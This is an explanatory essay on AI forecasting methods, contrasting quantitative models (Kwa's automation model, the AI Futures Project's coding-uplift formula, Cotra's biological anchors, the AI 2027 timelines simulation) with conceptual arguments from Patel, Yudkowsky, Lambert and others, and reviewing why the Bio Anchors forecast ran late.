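# Quantitative models and conceptual arguments in forecasting AI progress and risk

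## What separates a quantitative model of AI's future from a conceptual argument?

AI forecasting means predicting when AI systems will reach some level of ability, how fast they will improve from there, and how much danger they will bring. Academics, AI companies, think tanks and users of forecasting sites all make these predictions, and their answers can differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives two examples. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), under a looser definition, was about 2033 in early 2026. The looser definition explains some of that gap, but it can't explain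 all such disagreement, because people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timing and risk.

Some of the remaining disagreement about AI's future is about method. Some forecasters build quantitative models, which are sets of equations and parameter values that turn stated inputs into a date, a rate or a probability. Others rely on conceptual arguments, reasoning from what AI systems are and how they develop to a conclusion about the future, without computing it from parameters.

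### Terms

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A person may expect takeoff to start soon and still think it will last for decades.

Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company triples its computation and finds algorithms that need half as much for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, measured by how long a person would need for the task. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the measure in 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

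A parameter is a number the modeller must supply. A structural assumption is a choice about the model's form, such as which curve to use or which factors to leave out. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026), by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, has examples of both. Kwa's model has eight parameters. One sets how much effective compute must grow for the automated share of AI research to rise from 50% to 73%, and Kwa lets it range from about 4.5-fold to about 67-fold. Kwa also assumes that the automated share follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. This assumption is structural because it holds whatever values the eight parameters take.

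Since Kwa doesn't know the right parameter values, he draws them at random from ranges and runs the model many times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of results instead of a single date. In the median run, AI does 99% of AI research by 2032. Kwa also does a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to see how far the result moves. Slower conversion of ability into automation and a steeper rise in the difficulty of improving software delay the date most. Changing the relative weight of labour and computation in research barely shifts it.

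### A model with three inputs

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) presents a model small enough to work by hand. The three belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Their model forecasts when AI will reach a milestone they call Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. They had earlier estimated this date from time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. So they now put most weight on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

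An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help at all. Subtracting one therefore leaves the part of the speed that AI adds, and the model has this remainder growing exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If u is the uplift today, U the uplift at which Automated Coder arrives and d the doubling time in months, then

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20x. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months at 5 months each. Counted from mid-August 2026, this puts the arrival of Automated Coder in May 2028, the same date the group's online calculator gives.

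The table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two at Kokotajlo's medians.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Threshold 32x instead of 20x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months instead of 5 | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift 1.2x instead of 2x | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4x instead of 2x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |

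The threshold has a limited effect on the wait because of the logarithm. Doubling the distance to be covered adds only one more doubling, or five months. The wait is proportional to the doubling time. The present uplift has a strong effect when it is low, since a drop from 2x to 1.2x cuts the uplift above 1x from 1 to 0.2, and making up the lost doublings takes a year. With the fast values together (4x now, doubling every 3.5 months), the wait is nine months. With the slow ones (1.2x now, a 32x threshold), it is three years. A Monte Carlo run would show how the results are distributed between these cases.

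The estimate of present uplift rests partly on measurement. METR (2026) ran an experiment from August 2025 in which experienced open-source developers listed their tasks and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each. Developers who had also taken part in an earlier study finished 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% faster, though both confidence intervals include zero effect. Kokotajlo and his co-authors read these results as an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks the true figure is higher, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The developers also weren't engineers at an AI company, whose uplift is the figure used in the model. A survey of Anthropic's staff from April 2026 found an average self-reported uplift of 4x, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a private estimate of 1.7x for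 AI research labour as a whole. Kokotajlo chose 2x by judging where the true value lies among these estimates.

Better data on output wouldn't settle it either. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) shows that this one figure fits very different speedups, depending on how well extra code can stand in for the rest of a researcher's work. If it is a poor substitute, people shift their hours away from coding, and an eightfold output then implies that they code some 23 times as fast. If it is a nearly perfect substitute they pour their hours into coding, and the implied speedup is only 4.2x. The top of that range is already past Kokotajlo's threshold, while the bottom is twice his estimate for the present. (Both figures count a line of code today as equal to a line in 2021, and Kwa suspects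 that AI code is wordier.)

The doubling time is less certain. Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months for the remainder. But the 1.25x is a median among some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the 4x is a geometric mean from a later survey, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The forecast uses 3.5 months instead, because the model behind the 4x figure was above Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo raises this to 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose subjective sense is that uplift grows more slowly. The threshold is a guess, because no company is known to have reached the milestone. The group's full model puts it at 32x, and Kokotajlo lowers it to 20x because that model ignores the possibility that AIs can do a coding task but less efficiently than people.

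The three inputs also can't express some assumptions, including the shape of the curve. Suppose that uplift rises in a straight line, by 1x every five months. This line and Kokotajlo's exponential both reach 3x after five months, and after ten they are still close, at 4x and 5x. But the line takes 90 months to reach 20x and gets there in February 2034, almost six years after the exponential. None of the changes in the table shifts the date by nearly as much. Lifland and colleagues expect growth to be faster than exponential, with doublings that shorten as Automated Coder approaches, and their full model allows for this. A modeller can add a fourth parameter for curvature and vary it too, but must still choose the family of curves and guess the value. That guess can outweigh everything else, and Kwa notes that one parameter of this kind in the full AI Futures Model could move Automated Coder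 from 2028 to 2049.

The formula also stops at 20x. It doesn't cover whether a company with an Automated Coder then gets AI that can do research, run a business, or learn an unfamiliar job, which is the question many people care about.

### An argument about the same future

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assesses how close AGI is without using a formula. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) observes that AI companies spend heavily on training environments that teach their models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People can pick up new software on the job without rehearsing it beforehand. Patel argues that if models will soon be able to do the same, the companies are wasting their money, and if they won't, AGI is not close. He takes the spending as a sign of what the companies expect. He adds that most jobs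 consist of small, local skills that would never justify their own training run, such as telling whether a dot on one laboratory's slides is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell).

Patel is very skeptical of the obvious reply that the companies only need to train a superhuman AI researcher, and that a million copies of it will then work out how to make machines learn as people do. The automated researcher would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century, without a child's ability to learn.

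Someone who accepts every step of this argument can also accept a forecast of May 2028 for Automated Coder, but would deny that much follows from it. No value of u, d or U corresponds to Patel being right or wrong.

Kokotajlo had an answer to this sort of worry, which is also conceptual. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's post introducing the full model, he names learning on the job as one of two limits of current AI that seem especially plausible to him. But he doubts that AI research needs it to speed up dramatically. A company might compensate by regularly updating its models on what all its deployed agents have learned, and once research has sped up, new kinds of AI should soon follow. The two men's main disagreement is whether a system without human-like learning can do the research that would produce it, and neither supports his view with a calculation.

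### A range of methods

Modellers also rely on argument, and they adjust or overrule their models' results. The AI Futures Project stands behind "all-things-considered" forecasts, which are a forecaster's final judgement after adjusting a model's output for what the model leaves out. In August 2026 Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model doesn't represent. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his dates one month earlier because events seemed to be running at about three-quarters of the speed of *AI 2027*. Assuming AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, their medians were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), and their 90th percentiles ranged from April 2030 to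 October 2070, although all three used the same equations. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three had moved towards faster progress in less than three months.

Conceptual arguments often include numerical estimates. Patel thinks human-level learning on the job may take another 5 to 10 years and expects AGI within a decade or two. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reviews the public evidence and, without using an equation, estimates a 60% or higher chance that AI research will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

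Sometimes a conceptual argument contains an implicit equation. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will help to build better AI but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. One source of friction is supervision. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four AI agents at once, but only some people gain more from thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of three hundred tasks a day to assign. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share f of a job becomes almost instant and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). Automating 90% of a job makes it at most ten times faster, and a twentyfold speedup requires automating 95%. Kwa's eight-parameter model contains the same expression. Almost the only difference on this point is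 that Lambert leaves f unstated, while Kwa gives it a starting range of 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026.

Arguments with almost no quantity in them are rarer. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi comes close to making one in a video clip that Häggström (2026) quotes and disputes in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. She says that nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build a machine smarter than people, since anyone who could would have built it already, and concludes that talk of AI soon doing so is pure speculation. Häggström objects that nobody can spell out how to make any invention before it is invented, so the same reasoning would have led a Stone Age planner to leave the wheel out of a forecast.

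Most forecasters work somewhere between Hattiangadi's approach and a bare formula, but they disagree sharply about which part of the work a forecast should rely on most.

### The two positions

Those who favour quantitative models argue that everyone already uses a model, even if only a mental one. *Limits to Simulated Growth* (Recht, 2026) reports that the engineer Jay Forrester made this case in 1971 for computer simulations of companies and cities. Forrester argued that policymakers base every decision on mental models, and that a computer model differs in stating its assumptions openly, so other people can adjust them. Similarly, a person who says that automated coding won't lead to AGI for twenty years holds some view about how quickly the remaining obstacles will be overcome. Until they write that view down, nobody, including them, can check whether its parts are consistent. The AI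 Futures Project calls the rival method "intuition informed by arguments", and says that its own forecasters depend on it too. But there are too many considerations to weigh mentally, and the group's best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. Explicit models also show which disagreements matter most to a forecast. In the three-parameter model, choosing 20x rather than 32x changes the forecast by four months, while a disagreement about today's uplift can change it by a year or more. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, anyone can check the model to find where the error arose.

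Those who favour conceptual argument think the hard part of forecasting is finding the right concepts, not doing the arithmetic. Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, writes in *The Doom Franchise* (2026) of "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations". On this view, modellers settle most of the answer when they choose a curve. An exponential gives 2028, a straight line gives 2034, and the data available at the time don't settle which is right. Drawing the parameters at random widens the spread around the chosen curve but doesn't account for curves and mechanisms nobody thought of. Sensitivity analysis has the same limitation, since it ranks only the inputs someone included. The forecast depends on whether systems built like today's can become general at all, and the only way to make progress on that question is to argue about what they are and how they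 learn. A model can also quantify only phenomena that someone has already described, which is why one reader, in a comment reprinted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, was much more excited about qualitative forecasts of new types of phenomena. In their view, a date given to the nearest month draws attention away from the work of finding the right concepts.

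## What went wrong with the biological anchors forecast, and did its critics see it?

The dispute over method has at least one test case old enough to check. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, wrote a draft report on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's median estimate was around 2050. By February 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander looked back at the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the discussion had moved to dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can score the date yet, but Cotra derived it from a handful of growth rates, which can now be compared with several years of data.

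Critics went after the forecast early, and they disagreed with one another about what was wrong with it.

### How the forecast worked

Cotra asked when some company could afford enough computation to train an AI comparable to a human brain. People call the forecast Bio Anchors because its estimates of the computation needed come from biology. Alexander went through the steps with rounded figures in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

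Cotra started by estimating the brain's computation. A human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires roughly once a second, and each spike is equivalent to perhaps one arithmetic operation, which makes 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra multiplied this by ten, reasoning that engineers' designs tend to do worse than nature's. Training such a system takes vastly more computation than running it. Cotra assumed the AI would be a neural network with 10¹⁵ adjustable connections, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, and used data from past training runs to estimate how much computation training would take.

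That cost depends on how long the AI has to act before it finds out whether it acted well. A slot machine gives its answer in a second, while the founder of a company may wait ten years. Cotra didn't know which of these general intelligence resembles, so she made three versions, with feedback after minutes, hours or years. Each step up multiplies the computation by a thousand. (This delay isn't the time horizon that METR measures.)

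One of the other estimates multiplies the brain's computing speed by the roughly one billion seconds of a childhood. Another adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since neurons evolved, treating every animal as a nematode worm because the rest hardly change the total. A third uses the size of the human genome in place of the size of the network. Cotra weighted all six estimates by how plausible they seemed. According to *Grokking Bioanchors*, an explainer by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she reserved the last 10% of the weight for the possibility that all six were far too low.

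| Anchor | Operations needed to train the AI | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of these too low | more | 10% |

Three trends then make training affordable. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half. She expected someone to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, with spending doubling every two years after that until it approached 1% of national GDP.

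For example, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so a training run of 10³³ operations would have cost $10 quadrillion. If the computation needed and its price both halve every two and a half years, each halves eight times by 2040, and the cost falls by a factor of 65,536 to about $150 billion. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches about $180 billion in 2040, enough to cover the run, so this anchor gives a date of about 2040. Larger requirements give later dates. The full mixture of anchors, with wide uncertainty around each, gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

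### What the critics expected to go wrong

The most sweeping objection came in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters. Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong and has argued about AI timelines since the 1990s. He thought that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computation but not the knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how much computation a given amount of knowledge saves. In his view, ignorance of either the knowledge or its effect is enough to invalidate the forecast, however carefully forecasters estimate the available computation.

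Yudkowsky's example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match the brain's speed. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky answered the objection that Moravec had simply forgotten to count the computation needed for training. He argued that nobody in 1988 could have known that AI would come to need enormous training runs, and that Cotra was just as badly placed to know what would matter by 2050. He also pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which a computer can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argued that they will use computation differently too, and that the comparison seems reasonable only because we don't understand how either of them uses it.

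Cotra's model included a term for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought it described the wrong kind of progress. If algorithms had only doubled in efficiency every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should be able to reproduce any AI of 2021 with about fifty times the computation, and he didn't believe they could. He expected that researchers with thirty years and a strong incentive would find different methods that needed less computation, which would probably make Cotra's dates too late.

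Yudkowsky had his imaginary opponents ask how anybody could know that Cotra's figure was too high if nobody knew how much computation AGI needs. He conceded that there was "some justice" to this and distinguished the two claims. He thought the method gave very little information about dates, and his own view of AI separately led him to think Cotra's dates were too late. He declined to name a year, but admitted that he behaved like someone whose median fell well before 2050.

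Alexander reports another objection, from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who thought the whole model depended on one assumption, that computation will keep getting cheaper as Moore's Law describes. If it does, there will eventually be enough computation for anything, even re-running evolution, and the anchors add little. Nostalgebraist also noted, almost as an aside, that the forecast relied on a rate of algorithmic progress taken from one paper about image classifiers. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this than on any other main component.

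Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had entered the halving times for price and algorithms as single fixed values, which made her range of dates too narrow. He also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did.

Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with the report, identified a related problem while defending the importance of hardware, which is that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the goal used to measure it. In a comment that Astral Codex Ten reprints, he compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. Modern algorithms would have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost far more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks like the bigger factor. But if the goal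 is to play as well as the programs of 2015, algorithms look much more important, because the old ones basically can't play that well on any hardware.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with many of the criticisms but still defended the method. He thought developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI by the brute-force route in Cotra's calculation. But he argued that if that route would work at all, someone would probably have taken it or found a cheaper one by the time it became affordable, so the calculation gives a rough latest date. Cotra had made the same argument in the report. She then allowed for delays from obstacles the model leaves out, such as a lack of suitable training data, and ended up treating the result as a central estimate.

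Karnofsky also answered the point about the brain's 20 watts, in a reply that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He would take a forecast based on electricity seriously if AI had steadily improved as its power use rose, and had begun to handle vision and speech as that use approached the brain's, which is roughly what happened with computation. He thought it odd to be confident that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040, when neural networks had produced most of the past decade's breakthroughs.

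He also argued that the forecast should be compared with what people would otherwise believe, which was mostly that nothing like this was close. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* offers some support for that. It draws on a tournament for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, but Cotra's model gives about 35% when it uses the superforecasters' own estimates of prices and spending. Without a model, nobody would have had a reason to ask why the two figures differ. Perhaps the superforecasters thought that AI needs far more computation than Cotra assumed, or perhaps they hadn't worked out what their estimates implied.

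The forecast is still consistent with the evidence if it is read as a latest date, since a claim that transformative AI should arrive by the 2050s allows for it arriving in 2032. But a latest date gives no reason to doubt earlier ones, and people at Open Philanthropy relied on the model for more than that. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled that the model's 2020 output, about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, was close to her all-things-considered forecast at the time. Karnofsky wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%.

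### What the growth figures showed

John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) took a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extends Cotra's framework by letting AI speed up AI research, and replaced its growth rates with ones that Epoch AI had measured. Alexander then applied the comparison to Cotra. By his figures, Cotra and Davidson projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch's data give 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and prices were close, which is impressive because it means they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They didn't account for companies also training for longer. Their main error was on algorithms, which improved about 3-fold a year instead of the projected 1.3-fold.

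A simplified calculation shows how this changes the date. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose AGI needs 10¹² times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is 12 / log₁₀ g years, which is about 22 years at g = 3.6 and 12 years at g = 10.7. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress raises g to 3.6 × 3 / 1.3 ≈ 8.3 and gives a wait of about 13 years. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger compute gaps. It assumes constant growth, which won't last long if spending hits a limit.

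| Distance to AGI from GPT-3 | Growth of 3.6x a year | Only algorithms corrected (8.3x) | Epoch's figure (10.7x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 orders of magnitude | 14 years | 9 years | 8 years |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 22 years | 13 years | 12 years |
| 16 orders of magnitude | 29 years | 17 years | 16 years |

This supports Alexander's reading that the model's structure was sound and one parameter was wrong. It also supports nostalgebraist's point that an elaborate model's results could depend on one or two parameters, although nostalgebraist thought a different parameter mattered most and mentioned this one only in passing.

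Cotra's main source for the mistaken estimate was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months, or 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not yet at transformative AI. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies by a factor of ten depending on whether the task is easy or hard. Matching AlexNet was easy, so the estimate ran into Christiano's chess problem again.

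Hobbhahn's remedy would have been of limited help. Besides the AlexNet result, Cotra cited halving times of 13 to 36 months in other fields. Even the fastest of these is only a 1.9-fold improvement a year, which gives a wait of about 17 years in the simplified calculation. A range covering all the evidence in the report would therefore have widened the forecast but still excluded what happened. Including it required a guess beyond the published data, which Hobbhahn made.

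A careful sensitivity analysis could still have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithms. Alexander tried a rough one in 2022, but he changed several settings at once. He made algorithms improve faster, slowed the fall in prices, lowered maximum spending and economic growth, and altered the weights on the anchors. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". The faster algorithms had pulled the date forward while other changes pushed it back.

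The corrected value has decent support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, all between about 3-fold and 4-fold a year. But the rate depends heavily on what one measures. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates a far higher rate for catching up with an existing model. One reader objects that this result comes mainly from a few models whose makers used huge amounts of computation to make up for poor algorithms.

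### Was it only one parameter?

When Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch's measured growth rates, the date for AGI moved from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation that full automation needs from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², and the two changes together give late 2028. His scenarios, which allow for different slowdowns, average about 2030. Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, but he doesn't mention the cut in required computation.

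The cut of almost four orders of magnitude replaced the very quantity that the anchors were supposed to supply. Crox guessed that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a million times more effective compute. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. (Some biology survives even here, since Davidson's millionfold gap draws partly on how animals' behaviour changes with the size of their brains.)

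Crox's growth figures also differ from Alexander's. He puts Davidson's original assumption at about 2.5-fold a year and the measured rate at about 12-fold. In Davidson's settings, physical computation roughly doubles each year, while Epoch found it growing four- to fivefold. On these numbers, the error about physical computation mattered about as much as the error about algorithms.

Cotra's model also limited how far algorithms could ever improve. For the brain-sized network with feedback after hours, they could cut the computation needed to about a thousandth of its 2020 level. Algorithms reach that limit in 2045 if the requirement halves every two and a half years, but in a little over six years if it falls 3-fold a year. For the anchor that gave 2040 in the worked example, changing only the rate of algorithmic progress to 3-fold a year moves the date to 2037 or 2038 with the limit, and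 to 2030 without it. Correcting the famous halving time alone would therefore have brought the date forward by only two or three years. Moving it to 2030 would also have required dropping the limit, which was an assumption about the form of the model.

Some people doubt that a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have changed the forecast. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure had more or less fixed the result in advance. If Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Yudkowsky had hinted at this in 2021 by citing Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Alexander replies that Cotra had little freedom in choosing the rate because there was really only one usable study, and that the forecast would still have been far too late if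 she had rounded the study's figure up instead of down. The commenter answers that Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022 through roughly five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate for algorithms. She attributed the changes largely to thinking more and talking to people, so there was evidently room for an earlier date. The commenter doesn't accuse Cotra of deceit and grants that the suspicion is very hard to test.

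Kokotajlo's experience supports the same conclusion. He recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each value to the one he believed, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the method can produce either 2030 or 2050, people should admit that the intuition comes first and the parameters follow. Kokotajlo says that in his case, playing with the model shifted his intuitions, although he grants that intuition still plays a central role. Both can be right, since the spreadsheet showed Kokotajlo and Cotra which values they disagreed about but gave them no way to settle those values.

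### Was the method unsound?

Yudkowsky's defenders draw a harsher lesson from the episode than Alexander does. They compare Bio Anchors with a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses to get a usable answer. If five independent guesses are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of less than five. But this works only when every guess is roughly right. A guess with no real connection to the quantity it is meant to estimate can be off by any factor, and can make the product just as wrong.

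Averaging doesn't fix this. It helps when someone has several noisy measurements of the same thing, but Cotra's anchors were rival ideas about what to measure, so their average is only as good as the judgement that produced them. The defenders think the nematodes should have been a warning, since the computation inside individual worms has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to design a mind. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, and that dropping everything except a brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days barely changes the date. The critics reply that if a process yields worthless extremes, one shouldn't trust its middle either. Doubts about combining so many approaches may predate the outcome. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and the summary in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* gives the draft's "ecumenical" approach as his main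 criticism.

Crox's figure of 2 × 10³² is weak evidence that the forecast's middle estimate was good. It is within a factor of five of the 10³³ in Alexander's rounded version, but it depends on the same guess about 2.5% of tasks, and Crox's own conservative scenario needs 10³⁵. Nobody will know how much computation AGI takes until somebody builds it, so Yudkowsky's complaint on this point stands. But that uncertainty now affects the predicted date less, because effective compute is growing faster. An error of four orders of magnitude moves the date by seven years when effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and by about four years when it grows 10.7-fold.

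The defenders also think Yudkowsky was right about new methods. Reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering, arrived in 2024. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly a hundred times the training computation of the one before, while GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Progress sped up anyway, which a forecast based only on training computation can't explain. Alexander considers this an interesting kink in the trend, but too small to matter much across twelve orders of magnitude. Others add that the gain will be hard to repeat, because using more computation for every answer soon costs more than hiring a person.

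The order of events supports Alexander here. Crox's figure of 3-fold a year includes little effect from reasoning models, which he says might raise it to 10-fold or more. Ordinary progress within deep learning was therefore enough to make the forecast wrong before reasoning models added anything.

Yudkowsky had allowed for that possibility as well. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he wrote that even a fairly small advance within deep learning would invalidate the calculation if it cut costs by more than half every two years, which is roughly what happened. His specific guesses did less well. His example of such an advance was mixture-of-experts, a technique that splits a network into specialised parts. He said he didn't really expect it to go anywhere (adding that he wouldn't advertise a technique he thought promising), but it has since become common in large language models. He also suspected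 that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stall at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Today's models are far beyond GPT-4, but their makers did more than scale up that design, so his prediction remains untested.

Yudkowsky deserves credit for saying that Cotra's forecast of 2050 was too late, assuming that AGI comes soon. If it comes after 2040, her forecast will turn out closer than a guess of 2030, the year for which he once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds, not entirely seriously.

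Part of the remaining dispute is about how to account for new discoveries. Any discovery that gets more ability out of the same computation can be added to Cotra's model afterwards as a higher rate of algorithmic progress, as Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents propose. Anyone in 2020 could have used her equations to work out how fast methods had to improve for AGI to arrive by 2030. But predicting whether they would improve that fast required evidence about AI research, and the main evidence was a single paper about image classifiers.

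## How did the choice of one curve shape the AI 2027 forecast?

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, was the next forecast after Cotra's to draw a large audience. It depended on the shape of a curve, and they had no paper to take that shape from. The forecast is a month-by-month story in which an AI company automates its coding in March 2027 and the automated coders help it build superintelligence within about a year. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. One of the research supplements, Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), describes a simulation used to estimate when the automated coders would arrive. The group has since replaced that model.

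### Two ways to reach a date

The simulation forecasts a milestone called the superhuman coder. A company has one when it could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include building experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

The simpler of the two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend. In March 2025 the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's scale, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic guessed a month and a half, both in working time at 2,000 hours a year. Lifland's figure is so high because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people who timed them weren't the best experts. Both forecasters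 expected the next doubling to take 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven months METR had measured since 2019 and the 3.5 months since 2024. The method then adds about four months to make the coder cheap and fast, shortens the total because AI speeds up research along the way, and subtracts about a month because companies have better models than they release.

The other method starts when AI reaches roughly the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close each gap between that benchmark and real work. Lifland, who trusted this method more, allowed 18 months for handling month-long projects, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 3 for working on several projects and learning a company's own systems, 7 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he hadn't thought of.

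| Median date for a superhuman coder | Time-horizon method | Gaps method | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | August 2027 | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 |

In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explains why his team at FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff contributed estimates, expected a longer wait for superhuman coding than the other forecasters did. None of the final medians was 2027, though the authors considered it one of the most likely single years.

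### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

Lifland and Jurkovic both had to decide whether each doubling would take the same time as the last, less time or more, before counting any help from AI. A constant doubling time is a straight line on METR's logarithmic graph, and the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls that line a great place to start a forecast. Lifland gave a constant doubling time 45%, superexponential growth 45% and slowing growth 10%. Jurkovic gave constant doubling 50%, superexponential growth 40% and slowing growth 10%. In the superexponential runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

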